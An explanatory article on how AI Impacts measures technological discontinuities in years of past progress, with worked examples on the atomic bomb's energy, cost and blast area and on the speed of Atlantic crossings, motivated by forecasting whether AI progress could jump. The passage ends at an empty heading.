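# How the choice of metric decides whether a technology looks like a sudden jump

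## What a discontinuity is and how its size is measured

According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, explosives improving at their earlier rate would have taken about seven thousand more years to match the energy per unit weight of the 1945 atomic bomb. The bomb was not clearly better than conventional explosives in energy per dollar, though that comparison is based on limited price records.

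A discontinuity is an advance in technology that arrives well before the past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years earlier it arrived than it would have if progress had continued at its earlier rate. The definition needs a metric, a quantity that someone tracks over time, such as energy per kilogram or cost per tonne. Two sensible metrics can give very different sizes for the same invention, and the atomic bomb is the extreme case.

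Much of the historical data on discontinuities comes from people who wanted to forecast artificial intelligence. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at the project AI Impacts, explained that forecasters can extrapolate from how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go, or from the rate at which machines replace workers. Both methods are much less useful if AI reaches human level in a jump rather than through more of the same gradual progress. Some observers expected a jump because software seemed open to sudden insights and a new algorithm needs no new factories. They also thought that the ingredients of intelligence might be simple, and that AI systems might speed up the writing of better AI systems.

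A jump would also change what people should prepare for. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) names two outcomes that arguably require a large discontinuity: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and a single moment of deployment that matters more than the rest. People had argued for years about whether to expect such a jump when Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, expressed disappointment that the argument had changed so few minds. The history of other technologies at least offered evidence that both sides could look up. Grace later told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that readers can weigh a new fact about cotton gins however they like.

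### The AI Impacts investigation

Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts. AI Impacts put its first collection of cases online in February 2015 and made its last substantial update in April 2020. By then its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covered 21 case studies and 38 trends, from building heights to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. Its primary authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

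To find candidate discontinuities, AI Impacts (2015) offered between $50 and $500 in August 2015 for each good example of abrupt progress. It asked for entries of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", so entrants had to supply the metric along with the invention. Ideally, the progress took less than a year and was more than twenty times faster than the normal annual rate. The team also asked Facebook and Quora users for examples and searched the web for images of abrupt-looking graphs. These efforts produced about ninety suggestions, of which about fifty were still unexamined or unfinished in December 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

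The researchers went looking for jumps, so the share of their trends that contain one is weak evidence of how common jumps are in technology generally. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper bound. It wanted to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find and in what circumstances they occur.

For each case, the researchers picked a metric and looked for data on it, usually at the same time, because their choice of metric often depended on which records survived. AI Impacts gives the imaginary example of fishing hooks that became radically stronger in 1997. A researcher would look up the strength of hooks over the years, but also annual spending on hooks and how many fish a single hook could catch. From a series of dated values, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress, calculated how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate, and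 subtracted the years that had actually passed.

### From units to years

The project's own example is a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five of those years have in fact passed, so the development is a discontinuity of 95 years. In general, for a trend that rises by a constant amount each year:

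$$D = \frac{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

Here *D* is the size of the discontinuity in years, *m* is the metric's value, and *t* is the date. "Old" marks the last data point before the advance, and *r* is the yearly progress up to that point.

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage instead. For those the calculation uses logarithms, with *g* as the yearly growth rate:

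$$D = \frac{\ln(m_{\text{new}}/m_{\text{old}})}{g} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the metric in the example grew by a third of one percent a year, which at 600 units is also two units a year. The natural logarithm of 800/600 is 0.288. Dividing by 0.00333 gives about 86 years, and subtracting five years leaves a discontinuity of about 81 years. The two formulas give similar results for a modest step like this one, but the difference becomes large for a huge step, which is why Grace remarked that a linear reading of the history of explosives would make the bomb's lead far more extreme.

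Years are a convenient unit because they allow comparisons between technologies as different as ships and superconductors. But they also make small steps look very large where earlier progress was slow. If the 600-unit metric had been rising by two units per century, an increase to 610 after five years would count as a discontinuity of 495 years.

### Choosing the trend

The result then depends on *r* or *g*, and estimating either takes a good deal of judgment. AI Impacts used the average progress between the first and last data points of a stretch of the record that a researcher chose, rather than fitting a line through all the points. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the researcher might judge a 1992 data point only against linear progress since 1967. By default, researchers treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and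 they leaned toward exponential in ambiguous cases where the curve bent upward. This is the cautious choice because, for a rising metric with the same two endpoints, the exponential formula always gives a smaller discontinuity than the linear one.

A metric can also speed up permanently, which is called a growth-rate change. The researchers kept the old trend after a single surprising advance and adopted a faster one only after two in a row. Suppose a metric climbs from 400 to 600 over a century and then gains 50 units every year. The first of those gains is a discontinuity of 24 years and the second is one of about 19. Later gains are not discontinuities, even though progress is still 25 times faster than before. A list of discontinuities therefore includes some that mark the start of a period of faster progress rather than isolated leaps.

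A long stagnation before a jump reduces the jump's measured size. If the 600-unit metric had stayed flat for a century and then risen straight to 800, the formula would give 100 years of progress minus 100 years elapsed, or zero. The past rate is calculated only up to the last data point before the jump, so the idle years don't lower it. AI Impacts intended this, so a jump that only returns the metric to its old trend does not count as a discontinuity. The rule suits someone who trusts the long-run trend, but it is harder to defend to someone living in the ninetieth flat year, who would reasonably have stopped expecting two units a year and would have found the leap very sudden.

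Incomplete records limit how well discontinuities can be measured. A point can be compared with a trend only if there are at least two earlier points, and the researchers excluded points where they suspected that earlier data were missing. They entered the highest value they were confident of, so a record somewhere between 10 and 12 went in as 10. This avoids overstating that record, but it makes the next step look larger. In the interview with Filan, Grace said that proving a jump is harder than people might think, because it takes evidence that things really were worse just beforehand. Sometimes a technology looks far ahead of its rivals only because nobody recorded the ones that were almost as good.

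### Ten years, a hundred years and "robust"

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100 years. Substantial discontinuities under 100 years are "moderate". The 95-year example is therefore moderate, and a development that reached 810 units would have been large.

The thresholds are round numbers, and they are hard to meet in a field that moves quickly. AI Impacts estimates that computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. That was a long time in computer chess, but only about half the lower threshold.

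An advance can pass a threshold without being surprising. If past data are sparse or noisy, many different lines fit them about equally well, and a new point will often land far from whichever line the researcher drew. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) therefore judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from a well-formed trend, and called those that did "robust". The more ambiguous the trend, the bigger a jump had to be to qualify. She did not use a statistical test, so another researcher with the same data could judge some cases differently. These judgments matter because fewer than a quarter of the substantial discontinuities qualified.

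Grace expected further checking to turn up many small corrections. She would not have been surprised if one or two events on the list of large robust discontinuities changed, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### Eight metrics for one machine

The formulas apply to a metric, and an invention does not come with one attached. A cotton gin is a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton so that the fibres can become cloth. AI Impacts lists eight quantities that a better gin might change:

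- how much cotton the gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions
- how much its users actually clean in a day
- how much they clean per worker per day
- the same figure, with corrections for the quality of the cotton and of the workers
- what it costs to produce a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton
- how many workers get hurt
- how common gins are
- what cotton is worth

Whether the cotton gin was a sudden leap can be judged by at least eight metrics, and these need not change together. An inventor who builds a gin twice as fast as earlier ones doubles the speed measured in the laboratory on the day the machine is finished. The number of gins in use depends on how quickly planters buy them, and the value of cotton depends on harvests and on the demand for cloth. A faster gin might also cost so much to run that a dollar buys no more clean cotton than before.

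Even these eight are not fully specific. A metric also needs a rule for how the information reaches the person measuring, and AI Impacts suggests, half in jest, "as claimed in a source findable by us within one day of searching online". It needs a time step as well. Grace defined a discontinuity to Filan as many years of earlier progress "in one go", but conceded that "one go" is vague. She got around this by building the interval into the metric. If an advance came as many small steps over ten minutes, you would check the metric every ten minutes and ask whether it jumped between checks.

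With this much freedom to choose a metric, anyone can manufacture a discontinuity. One example on the methodology page is the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one grocery store, over the period when her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. The researchers left out metrics like that, along with ones that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and near-copies of metrics already known to jump. If explosive power per gram jumps, for example, so will explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. The project also excluded jumps from zero. The first Xootr scooter, another of AI Impacts' examples, took the number of Xootr scooters in the world from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate.

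Grace considers a count of events more informative than a count of discontinuities, because the same jump can appear in arbitrarily many similar trends. Showing that an invention caused no jump at all is nearly impossible. Grace gave Filan the example of the printing press. A researcher who finds no discontinuity in pages printed per day has ruled out a jump only in that metric, and a similar metric may still contain one.

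### Features, performance proxies and value proxies

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they come to measuring the technology's purpose. A feature is a desirable property other than the technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the intensity of a lamp. A performance proxy comes close to measuring what the technology is for, such as the amount of cotton ginned per person per day or how well a treatment works against syphilis. A value proxy compares performance with cost. Examples include the real price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

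A separate classification groups the metrics by what they describe. Some are technical and concern basic physical quantities, others describe individual products, and a few cover an entire industry or society. At least 24 of the 38 trends are product or technical features. Only three are value proxies, which Grace notes were especially hard to measure, so the collection is weakest on the measures closest to what people pay for.

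Whether a metric describes a feature of a technology or its purpose also depends on whose purpose is in question. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, questions measuring bombs by energy per unit of mass, and suggests that energy per dollar may be the better measure if the goal was to explode things cheaply rather than lightly. On that view, energy per kilogram is a feature. For an air force whose planes can lift only so much, it is much closer to the purpose. Destruction per dollar would better reflect what a government at war wants than energy per dollar does, and the effect on its chance of winning would be better still. But these would probably be harder to measure, since Grace had trouble finding even the prices of explosives in use before the Second World War.

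## Nuclear weapons: energy per kilogram, cost and area destroyed

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive, so TNT scores 1. Grace reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly 0.5 to roughly 2 on this scale. The atomic bomb reached about 4,500 in 1945.

Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, weighed 4,700 kilograms and released the energy of around 20 kilotons of TNT, according to the historian Wellerstein (2013) in *Kilotons per kilogram*. It therefore released about 4,300 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, or about 4,500 times as much if the yield was 21 kilotons.

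### Seven thousand years or three million

On an exponential trend, going from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years means growth of 0.14 percent a year, or a doubling every five centuries. The step from 2 to 4,500 then takes

$$\frac{\ln(4500/2)}{\ln(2/0.5)/1000} = \frac{7.72}{0.00139} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years.}$$

Only about three years passed between the last chemical record and the bomb, so subtracting them makes no visible difference. AI Impacts got around 7,000 years because its inputs were slightly different. Its series runs from gunpowder, around the year 800, to 1942, and no chemical explosive had quite reached twice the power of TNT. With a span of 1,142 years and a top value of 1.8, for example, the same formula gives just under 7,000 years. Input changes well within the rounding therefore move the answer by more than a thousand years.

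A linear trend gives a much larger figure. Explosives had gained 1.5 units in a thousand years, or 0.0015 a year, and the bomb added 4,498, which is about three million years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts says only that a linear trend, like an exponential trend without the gunpowder data point, still gives more than three thousand years, which is true of the linear trend but about a thousand times too low.

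The bomb was a sudden jump in energy per kilogram under any plausible trend through the chemical explosives. For the jump to equal less than 100 years of earlier progress, their energy per kilogram would have had to grow by nearly 8 percent a year, doubling every nine years. TIME's wartime news item *Tough Stuff* reported as a novelty that the US Army was preparing to mass-produce an explosive 40 percent stronger than TNT, then the strongest bursting charge in general use.

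For chemical explosives, AI Impacts counted only the weight of the explosive itself, but for Fat Man it counted the whole bomb. Wellerstein lists about 2,400 kilograms of conventional explosive to squeeze the core, a 1,400-kilogram outer case, a 520-kilogram aluminium sphere and a 120-kilogram uranium layer around the core. The plutonium weighed 6.2 kilograms. If only the plutonium counts, the factor rises from 4,500 to about 3.2 million and the discontinuity to some 10,000 years. Which weight to use is debatable, since the plutonium would not have exploded without the other parts, but AI Impacts chose the one that makes the jump smaller.

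AI Impacts also calls Fat Man the first nuclear weapon, although the United States had dropped Little Boy, a uranium bomb, on Hiroshima three days earlier. Little Boy weighed 4,400 kilograms and released about 15 kilotons, or about 3,400 times the energy of the same mass of TNT. Using it instead of Fat Man hardly changes the result, shortening the discontinuity by about 200 years.

Progress stayed faster than its old pace after 1945. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1960 at five million times the energy of TNT per kilogram. That is a further gain of about 1,100 times in fifteen years, equal to another 5,000 years of progress at the medieval rate. Much of the gain came from hydrogen bombs, which add energy from fusion. The weapon designer Theodore Taylor, whom Wellerstein quotes, thought that about six kilotons per kilogram (six million times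 TNT) was close to the practical limit. Weapons in the current US stockpile fall below that level, mostly because designers came to prefer smaller warheads on accurate missiles. In AI Impacts' terms, the bomb was both a single jump and the start of a growth-rate change, which lasted about fifteen years before the metric levelled off.

### Why nothing came in between

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that hold atoms together in molecules. Fission splits the nucleus of an atom, where a much stronger force holds the protons and neutrons together. In both cases the energy comes from a difference in binding energy, the energy needed to pull something apart. If the products are bound more tightly than the original material, the difference is released as heat and motion.

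A ton of TNT contains 4.184 billion joules, according to physics.info, or about 10 electronvolts per molecule (an electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single particles). Wellerstein gives 17 kilotons for each kilogram of uranium-235 that fissions completely, or about 170 million electronvolts per atom, which is 17 million times as much. The ratio per kilogram is about the same, because a TNT molecule and a uranium-235 atom have nearly the same mass. Fat Man fell far short of this ratio because only about 15 percent of its plutonium split, and the rest of the bomb served only to make that happen. It still released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

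Many people would instead explain the jump by the threshold in a nuclear chain reaction. A lump of fissile material does almost nothing until it reaches a critical mass, and then it reacts extremely fast. Perhaps this ruled out weaker nuclear weapons that would have fallen between TNT and Fat Man. The threshold did affect how people built the bomb. The MAUD Committee (1941), the British group that judged a uranium bomb practicable, reported that nobody could test the principle on a small scale and listed this as an outstanding difficulty.

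Grace, examining an analogy between the bomb and AI, argued that the threshold explains very little of the jump. Older explosives also work by chain reactions, and nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if there had been no threshold and nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over those seven years, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year. She attributed the size of the jump to the existence of two natural sources of energy on very different scales, with nothing in between.

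Her argument takes the 1938 date as given. If small amounts of uranium could explode, someone might have noticed much sooner, and the threshold would then explain more of the jump. But later weapons support her argument. By Taylor's figures, pure fission warheads varied 200-fold in energy per kilogram, and the weakest yielded about 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram, or 500 times as much as TNT. If one of those had been the first nuclear weapon, it would still have been about 4,000 years ahead of the trend.

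The physical gap between chemical and nuclear explosives does not explain why people crossed it so quickly. Grace's later summary of the project adds two circumstances that may have helped. By the time scientists understood that a nuclear weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. If physicists had discovered fission in 1880, cruder and cheaper attempts might have come first. By Taylor's figures, though, even a crude weapon that worked would have been a leap.

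### What a ton of explosion cost

None of this physics implies that the new explosive was cheap. AI Impacts compared prices by working out the cost, in 2014 dollars, of releasing as much energy as one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 |
| TNT | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, average cost to 1946 | $111,000 |

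The average cost spreads the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs. The Brookings Institution estimates that the project cost $20 billion, and nine bombs of 20 kilotons make 180,000 tons, so the average is $111,000 a ton. (Wikipedia's figure of $26 billion would make it $144,000.) The average would have fallen with further production, to about $26,000 a ton if the factories had made another 81 bombs at the marginal cost.

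The estimate of marginal cost, meaning what one more bomb would have cost once the factories existed, comes from a conversation just before the Nagasaki mission took off. Admiral Purnell asked Sweeney, the pilot, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney answered, "About $25 million." AI Impacts converted this to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divided by 20,000 tons of TNT equivalent. This is the comparison's best figure for what a bomb cost to make, although Sweeney had no particular reason to know.

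AI Impacts dates its prices for conventional explosives to 1920, but its footnote cites congressional hearings on a 1918 spending bill, where a witness put TNT at 44 cents a pound and ammonium nitrate at 10 to 15.5 cents. American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so converting from 1918 raises TNT from $10,500 a ton to nearly $14,000, close to the bomb's marginal cost. The $5,600 figure for ammonium nitrate also uses the bottom of the witness's range. The top would give about $8,700, even without changing the year.

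Neither price dates from the Second World War. The closest is 15 cents a pound for TNT, given in the magazine Appalachian Places and apparently from shortly before the war. In 2014 dollars that is between $4,000 and a little over $5,000 a ton, depending on the exact year. At that price, energy from Fat Man cost three to four times as much as energy from TNT. But all these conventional prices are for the filling alone, while the $25 million presumably covers a finished weapon. An ordinary bomb also needs a steel case and a fuse, and AI Impacts warns that its conventional figures may be far too low for this reason.

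The same article shows that the military was willing to pay much more for a more powerful explosive of the same weight. It quotes $1.60 a pound for cyclonite, later called RDX, which was more than ten times the price of TNT, and describes it as twice as powerful. A buyer who cared only about energy per dollar would therefore have chosen TNT. Military experts first turned cyclonite down, partly because of the cost, but the Allies went on to use it during the war, mixed with TNT and other ingredients. One of these mixtures became the most effective underwater explosive of the war.

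Later nuclear weapons cost much less per unit of energy, though AI Impacts found only one later figure, from a 2013 American plan for about 3,000 weapons at $20 million each. At 50 kilotons per weapon, that is $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about one-fortieth of the cost per ton for Fat Man. Some of those weapons were refurbished rather than new, and one of the designs replaced a bomb with seven times the yield, so the figure is a poor guide to the lowest possible cost per ton. Hydrogen bombs probably brought the cost down long before 2013. If the American Mk-41, which had a yield of 25 megatons, had cost as much as Fat Man, its energy would have cost about $13 per ton.

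With only two dates, nobody can tell whether the cost fell steadily or in one drop around the arrival of the hydrogen bomb. AI Impacts also had no price series for explosives before 1945, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in years. Its conclusion that the first bombs were not clearly an improvement in energy per dollar still holds after the corrections, but mostly because the price of a bomb is uncertain by a factor of several.

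### Area grows more slowly than energy

An air force that bombs a city wants to destroy buildings, and a single large explosion is a wasteful way to do it. The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance. The radius within which the pressure is high enough to knock down a house therefore grows only as the cube root of the yield *Y*, and the area on the ground as the square of that radius:

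$$r \propto Y^{1/3}, \qquad A \propto Y^{2/3}$$

The area a bomb flattens grows roughly as its yield to the power 2/3, and 21,000 to the power 2/3 is about 760. A 21-kiloton bomb therefore flattens about as much ground as 760 one-ton bombs spaced so that their blasts do not overlap. The energy of the other 20,000 tons or so goes into the air above and into hitting the centre much harder than is needed to destroy it.

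The War Department gave a similar number after the war. *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947), its statement of official thinking published in the *Army-Navy Journal*, equates 20,000 tons in one charge with 800 to 900 tons in smaller, well-dispersed charges. The 2/3 rule gives the same range if the small charges weigh between 1.3 and 1.8 tons each, a reasonable size for a large wartime bomb. The agreement is reassuring, though the War Department may have used the same rule.

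The bomb was also expensive when measured by blast area. Fat Man cost $335 million and had the blast area of 760 one-ton bombs, which comes to about $440,000 for each bomb it replaced. A ton of TNT cost $10,500, about 40 times less, whereas the comparison by energy gave a factor of less than two. The TNT figure leaves out the dozens of aircraft needed to carry 760 bombs.

Measuring area destroyed instead of energy makes the jump smaller as a ratio, but not in years of past progress. Compared with an equally heavy charge of the best chemical explosive, Fat Man released about 2,250 times as much energy but covered only about 170 times the area, because area grows as the 2/3 power of energy. That exponent reduces both the logarithm of the jump and the past growth rate by a third, so the number of years stays the same. This holds whenever a metric on an exponential trend is replaced with a power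 of itself. Getting a smaller number of years requires a metric with a different history, as happens once aircraft are included in the calculation.

### Hiroshima and Tokyo

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the bombing's effects, estimated in 1946 how many bombers carrying conventional bombs would have done the same damage as each atomic bomb. Its estimate for Hiroshima was 220 B-29s, the largest American bombers of the war, carrying 2,100 tons of bombs: 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 of high explosive and 500 of anti-personnel fragmentation bombs. For Nagasaki, where hills shielded much of the city, it was 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons.

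These tonnages are higher than the 760 tons of the blast rule because the Survey assumed that crews would aim as well as they had in the last three months of the war, so many bombs would miss. It also counted casualties and fire damage, and fire destroyed a large part of Hiroshima. Even so, 2,100 tons is only about a seventh of the 15,000 tons of TNT that matched the bomb's energy.

On the night of 9 March 1945, five months before Hiroshima, B-29s dropped 1,667 tons of bombs on Tokyo and burned 15 square miles of the city. The atomic bomb flattened a little over 4 square miles of Hiroshima, and the two atomic bombs together destroyed 6 square miles. By the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's figures, the Tokyo raid also killed or injured more people than the attack on Hiroshima, about 185,000 compared with 110,000 to 120,000. A plot of the area destroyed in each raid during 1945 would show no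 upward jump in August, because the Tokyo raid in March had already destroyed more.

The Survey says that no later attack on a city was as destructive as the Tokyo raid. Two days afterwards, a raid of similar size destroyed only 2 square miles of Nagoya. It is fairer to compare Hiroshima with the whole ten-day campaign that began on 9 March, in which 1,595 sorties (flights by single aircraft) burned 31 square miles of four cities, or about 51 sorties per square mile. At this rate, destroying Hiroshima's 4 square miles would have taken a little over 200 aircraft, close to the Survey's estimate of 220. The atomic bomb's advantage was smaller when compared with the Tokyo raid alone. At the campaign's average bomb load, that raid needed about 280 aircraft, each of which burned about a twentieth of a square mile. The aircraft over Hiroshima destroyed about 75 times that area.

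There is no long data series for destruction per aircraft, so any trend before the atomic bomb is a rough assumption. Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* rates the B-29 at five times the bomb load of its predecessor, the B-17. If destruction per aircraft had been growing fivefold every ten years, the atomic bomb's 200-fold gain would represent 33 years of progress. That is a substantial discontinuity, but nowhere near a large one, and a tiny fraction of the 7,000 years for energy per kilogram. The results differ because bombers had existed for only a few decades and were improving quickly, whereas chemical explosives had improved slowly for a millennium.

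### The price of a square mile

H. H. Arnold, who had commanded the US Army Air Forces, thought the atomic bomb had made destruction cheap. He contributed to *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of warnings about atomic war. TIME's *World War III Preview* reports his estimate that B-29s carrying $200 million worth of atomic bombs could have done in a single day all the damage they did to Japan.

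Arnold must have had a much lower price in mind than Sweeney's $25 million a bomb, since his total would have bought only eight bombs at that price. American aircraft had attacked 66 Japanese cities. To buy even one bomb for each city, Arnold could have spent at most $3 million a bomb, or about $2,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, which is cheaper than even pre-war TNT.

The cost per square mile destroyed also depends on which price is used. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed about 3 square miles each, so a square mile cost about $1 million at Arnold's price and over $8 million at Sweeney's. For the fire raids of March 1945, the Survey records 22 lost aircraft and 9,373 tons of bombs. Nuclear Companion puts a B-29 at $620,000. If the bombs cost as much per pound as pre-war TNT, the raids cost about $530,000 per square mile in lost aircraft and bombs.

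That leaves out fuel, maintenance, crews and bases. If these came to more than about $9,000 a sortie, or 1.5 percent of the price of the aircraft, an atomic bomb costing $3 million was cheaper. A $25 million bomb was cheaper only if every sortie used up about $150,000, a quarter of the price of a new B-29, which is hard to believe. Arnold was therefore probably right about bombs from an established production line, but his claim is probably wrong if applied to the bombs of 1945.

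### What commanders were short of

The MAUD Committee compared these measures before anyone built a bomb. It expected uranium to be "considerably cheaper" than ordinary explosives for the energy released and the damage done. It assumed a £5 million factory would make three bombs a month, each equal to 1,800 tons of TNT. The real bombs were about ten times as powerful, and the programme cost about a hundred times as much. But the committee considered price less important than the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in air effort, which it regarded as "of overwhelming importance".

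Air effort meant aircraft, trained crews and the time they needed to return again and again, and a commander had a limited supply of each. This is where energy per kilogram mattered: a TNT bomb with Fat Man's yield would have weighed 20,000 tons, and no aircraft could have lifted it at any price. Cost mattered too, in a different way. The War Department wrote in 1947 that the bomb's high cost as a single weapon, along with its great destructive power, narrowly limited its use to major targets such as cities and industrial centres. (It also called the bomb "a decision in a package".)

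The area destroyed in a raid is the area destroyed per aircraft multiplied by the number of aircraft. Before August 1945 commanders could make up for weak bombs by sending more planes, and over Tokyo they sent hundreds. The atomic bomb raised damage per aircraft about 200-fold, but each atomic raid used only one bomb, so the total stayed within the range of earlier fire raids. A fleet as large as the one over Tokyo, with an atomic bomb in every aircraft, could have destroyed hundreds of square miles in a night, but the United States had far too few bombs for that. By the count AI Impacts uses, it had built nine and exploded five by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. At the average area destroyed per bomb in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the remaining four could have destroyed about 12 square miles, less than the B-29s had burned in Tokyo in one night.

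## Crossing the Atlantic: how a minimum range turns steady progress into a jump

The atomic bomb jumped ahead because no practical source of energy lies between chemical reactions and fission. A record can also jump when every technology behind it is improving steadily. The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped in this way. For centuries people, weapons and letters all crossed at the speed of a ship. The telegraph first carried short messages across faster than a ship in 1858, and aeroplanes did the same for people in 1919. In 1957 missiles made it possible to send weapons across faster than people.

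Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but for sixteen years this did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because no aeroplane could fly that far. The minimum range was an entry condition, a level of one property that a technology must reach before its performance on another, in this case speed, counts.

### Fast ships and short flights

Between 1841 and 1909, passenger liners raised the speed record from 11 to 26 knots in more than fifty small steps (a knot is 1.15 miles per hour). The fastest liner in regular service held an unofficial title later known as the Blue Riband, and AI Impacts suggests that competition for it may help explain the gradual progress. In 1909 the British liner *Mauretania* averaged 26.06 knots, which no liner beat for twenty years.

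The longest flight of 1903 covered 279 metres. The Wright brothers flew 39 kilometres in 1905, Henry Farman flew 234 kilometres in 1909, and Karl Ingold flew 1,699 kilometres in February 1914. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber 3,040 kilometres from Newfoundland to Ireland in about sixteen hours. AI Impacts puts their average speed at 106 knots, four times the *Mauretania*'s. Another aircraft had crossed with several stops a few weeks earlier, but Grace notes that it took more than ten days, over twice as long as the *Mauretania*. Stopping along the way therefore did not remove the range requirement.

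Alcock and Brown's flight put the Atlantic record centuries ahead of its trend, but it was not a speed record for aircraft. They averaged 122 miles per hour, and a French racing aircraft had already flown at 127 miles per hour in September 1913.

### Seven jumps on one route

AI Impacts counts the fastest crossing by any vehicle that could have delivered a living person, so its passenger record includes bombers and a spy plane. It contains seven discontinuities of at least ten years:

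| Year | Crossing | Knots | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon* (steamship) | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

The jump at Columbus's second voyage is the largest and the least well supported. The trend before it rests on two speeds, an estimated 2.7 knots in about the year 1000 and 3.3 knots on his first voyage. That is growth of 0.04 percent a year, so almost any improvement looks enormous by comparison. AI Impacts itself doubts that technology had much to do with the improvement. On the second voyage the crew had experience and knew where they were going, and if more people had crossed before 1492, the slow first voyage would probably not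 have been the record. Crossing times also depended on direction, because winds and currents favour the eastward crossing. In 1497 John Cabot's ship took 35 days to sail from Bristol to Newfoundland and 17 days to return.

The *Oregon*'s lead also falls from ten years to about eight, below the threshold, when measured from the last record held by a different ship, the *Alaska*. The ten-year figure compares the *Oregon* with its own record, set two weeks earlier in the other direction and only 0.02 knots faster than the previous best.

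The four jumps after 1919 come from a short series with few flights. The trend before the Condor, for example, is a line through two points, and Grace judged only the 1919 crossing to be a robust discontinuity. For Concorde, there is also a fifteen-year gap in which AI Impacts found no records. AI Impacts notes that an airliner built in 1965 set the subsonic record in 1979, at well below Concorde's speed. Even if an unrecorded flight had matched that subsonic record by 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead.

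### A model with two speeds and a date

The 1919 jump needs only two technologies and a date. Suppose that at time $t_0$ the old technology has speed $S_0$ and gains $s$ knots a year, while the new one has speed $N_0$ and gains $n$ knots a year. The new technology qualifies for the record at a later date $T$, when its range first reaches the width of the ocean. If it is ahead by then, its lead in years of the old technology's progress is

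$$D = \frac{N_0 - S_0}{s} + \left(\frac{n}{s} - 1\right)(T - t_0).$$

The first term is the new technology's head start, and the second is what it gains before it qualifies. The record jumps only if the new technology overtook the old one before the date $T$. If it qualifies while it is still slower, it doesn't affect the record until the two speeds cross, and then the record starts to climb faster.

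Grace uses the Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots. Liners reached that average in 1909, so a Flyer with enough range would have been about six years ahead of them in 1903. AI Impacts' usual procedure, which starts from the last actual record (23.5 knots in 1901), gives just under ten years. By either method, the Flyer would not have been a substantial discontinuity. Grace adds that the comparison favors the Flyer, because 30 miles per hour was a momentary maximum and the liners' speeds were averages over thousands of miles.

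From 1841 to 1909 the ships gained 0.221 knots a year. Going from the Flyer's 26 knots in December 1903 to 106 knots in June 1919 means a gain of 5.16 knots a year, about 23 times as fast. The model then gives

$$D = 5.8 + (23.3 - 1) \times 15.5 \approx 351 \text{ years.}$$

The model's total has to match AI Impacts' figure of 351 years, because the aircraft's growth rate is calculated from the 1919 speed. The model also shows where those years come from. The Flyer's head start accounts for only six of them, and the other 345 built up while aircraft lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, at about 22 years of ship progress for each year of waiting.

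The First World War may have lengthened that wait. It put the *Daily Mail*'s cash prize for the first non-stop crossing on hold, though military demand also improved the aircraft. Between December 1909 and February 1914 the distance record grew by about 60 percent a year, and at that pace an aeroplane could have flown 3,040 kilometres by the spring of 1915. The model gives a jump of about 260 years for a crossing at that date. But aircraft speeds did not follow a straight line, and Ingold's long flight of 1914 averaged only 56 knots. A crossing in 1915 at his speed would have been a jump of about 130 years over ships.

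Without a range requirement, the same aircraft would have shown a change in growth rate. Each of the first annual gains of five knots would have counted as a discontinuity of about 22 years, until researchers adopted the faster trend.

### Which trend makes it 351 years

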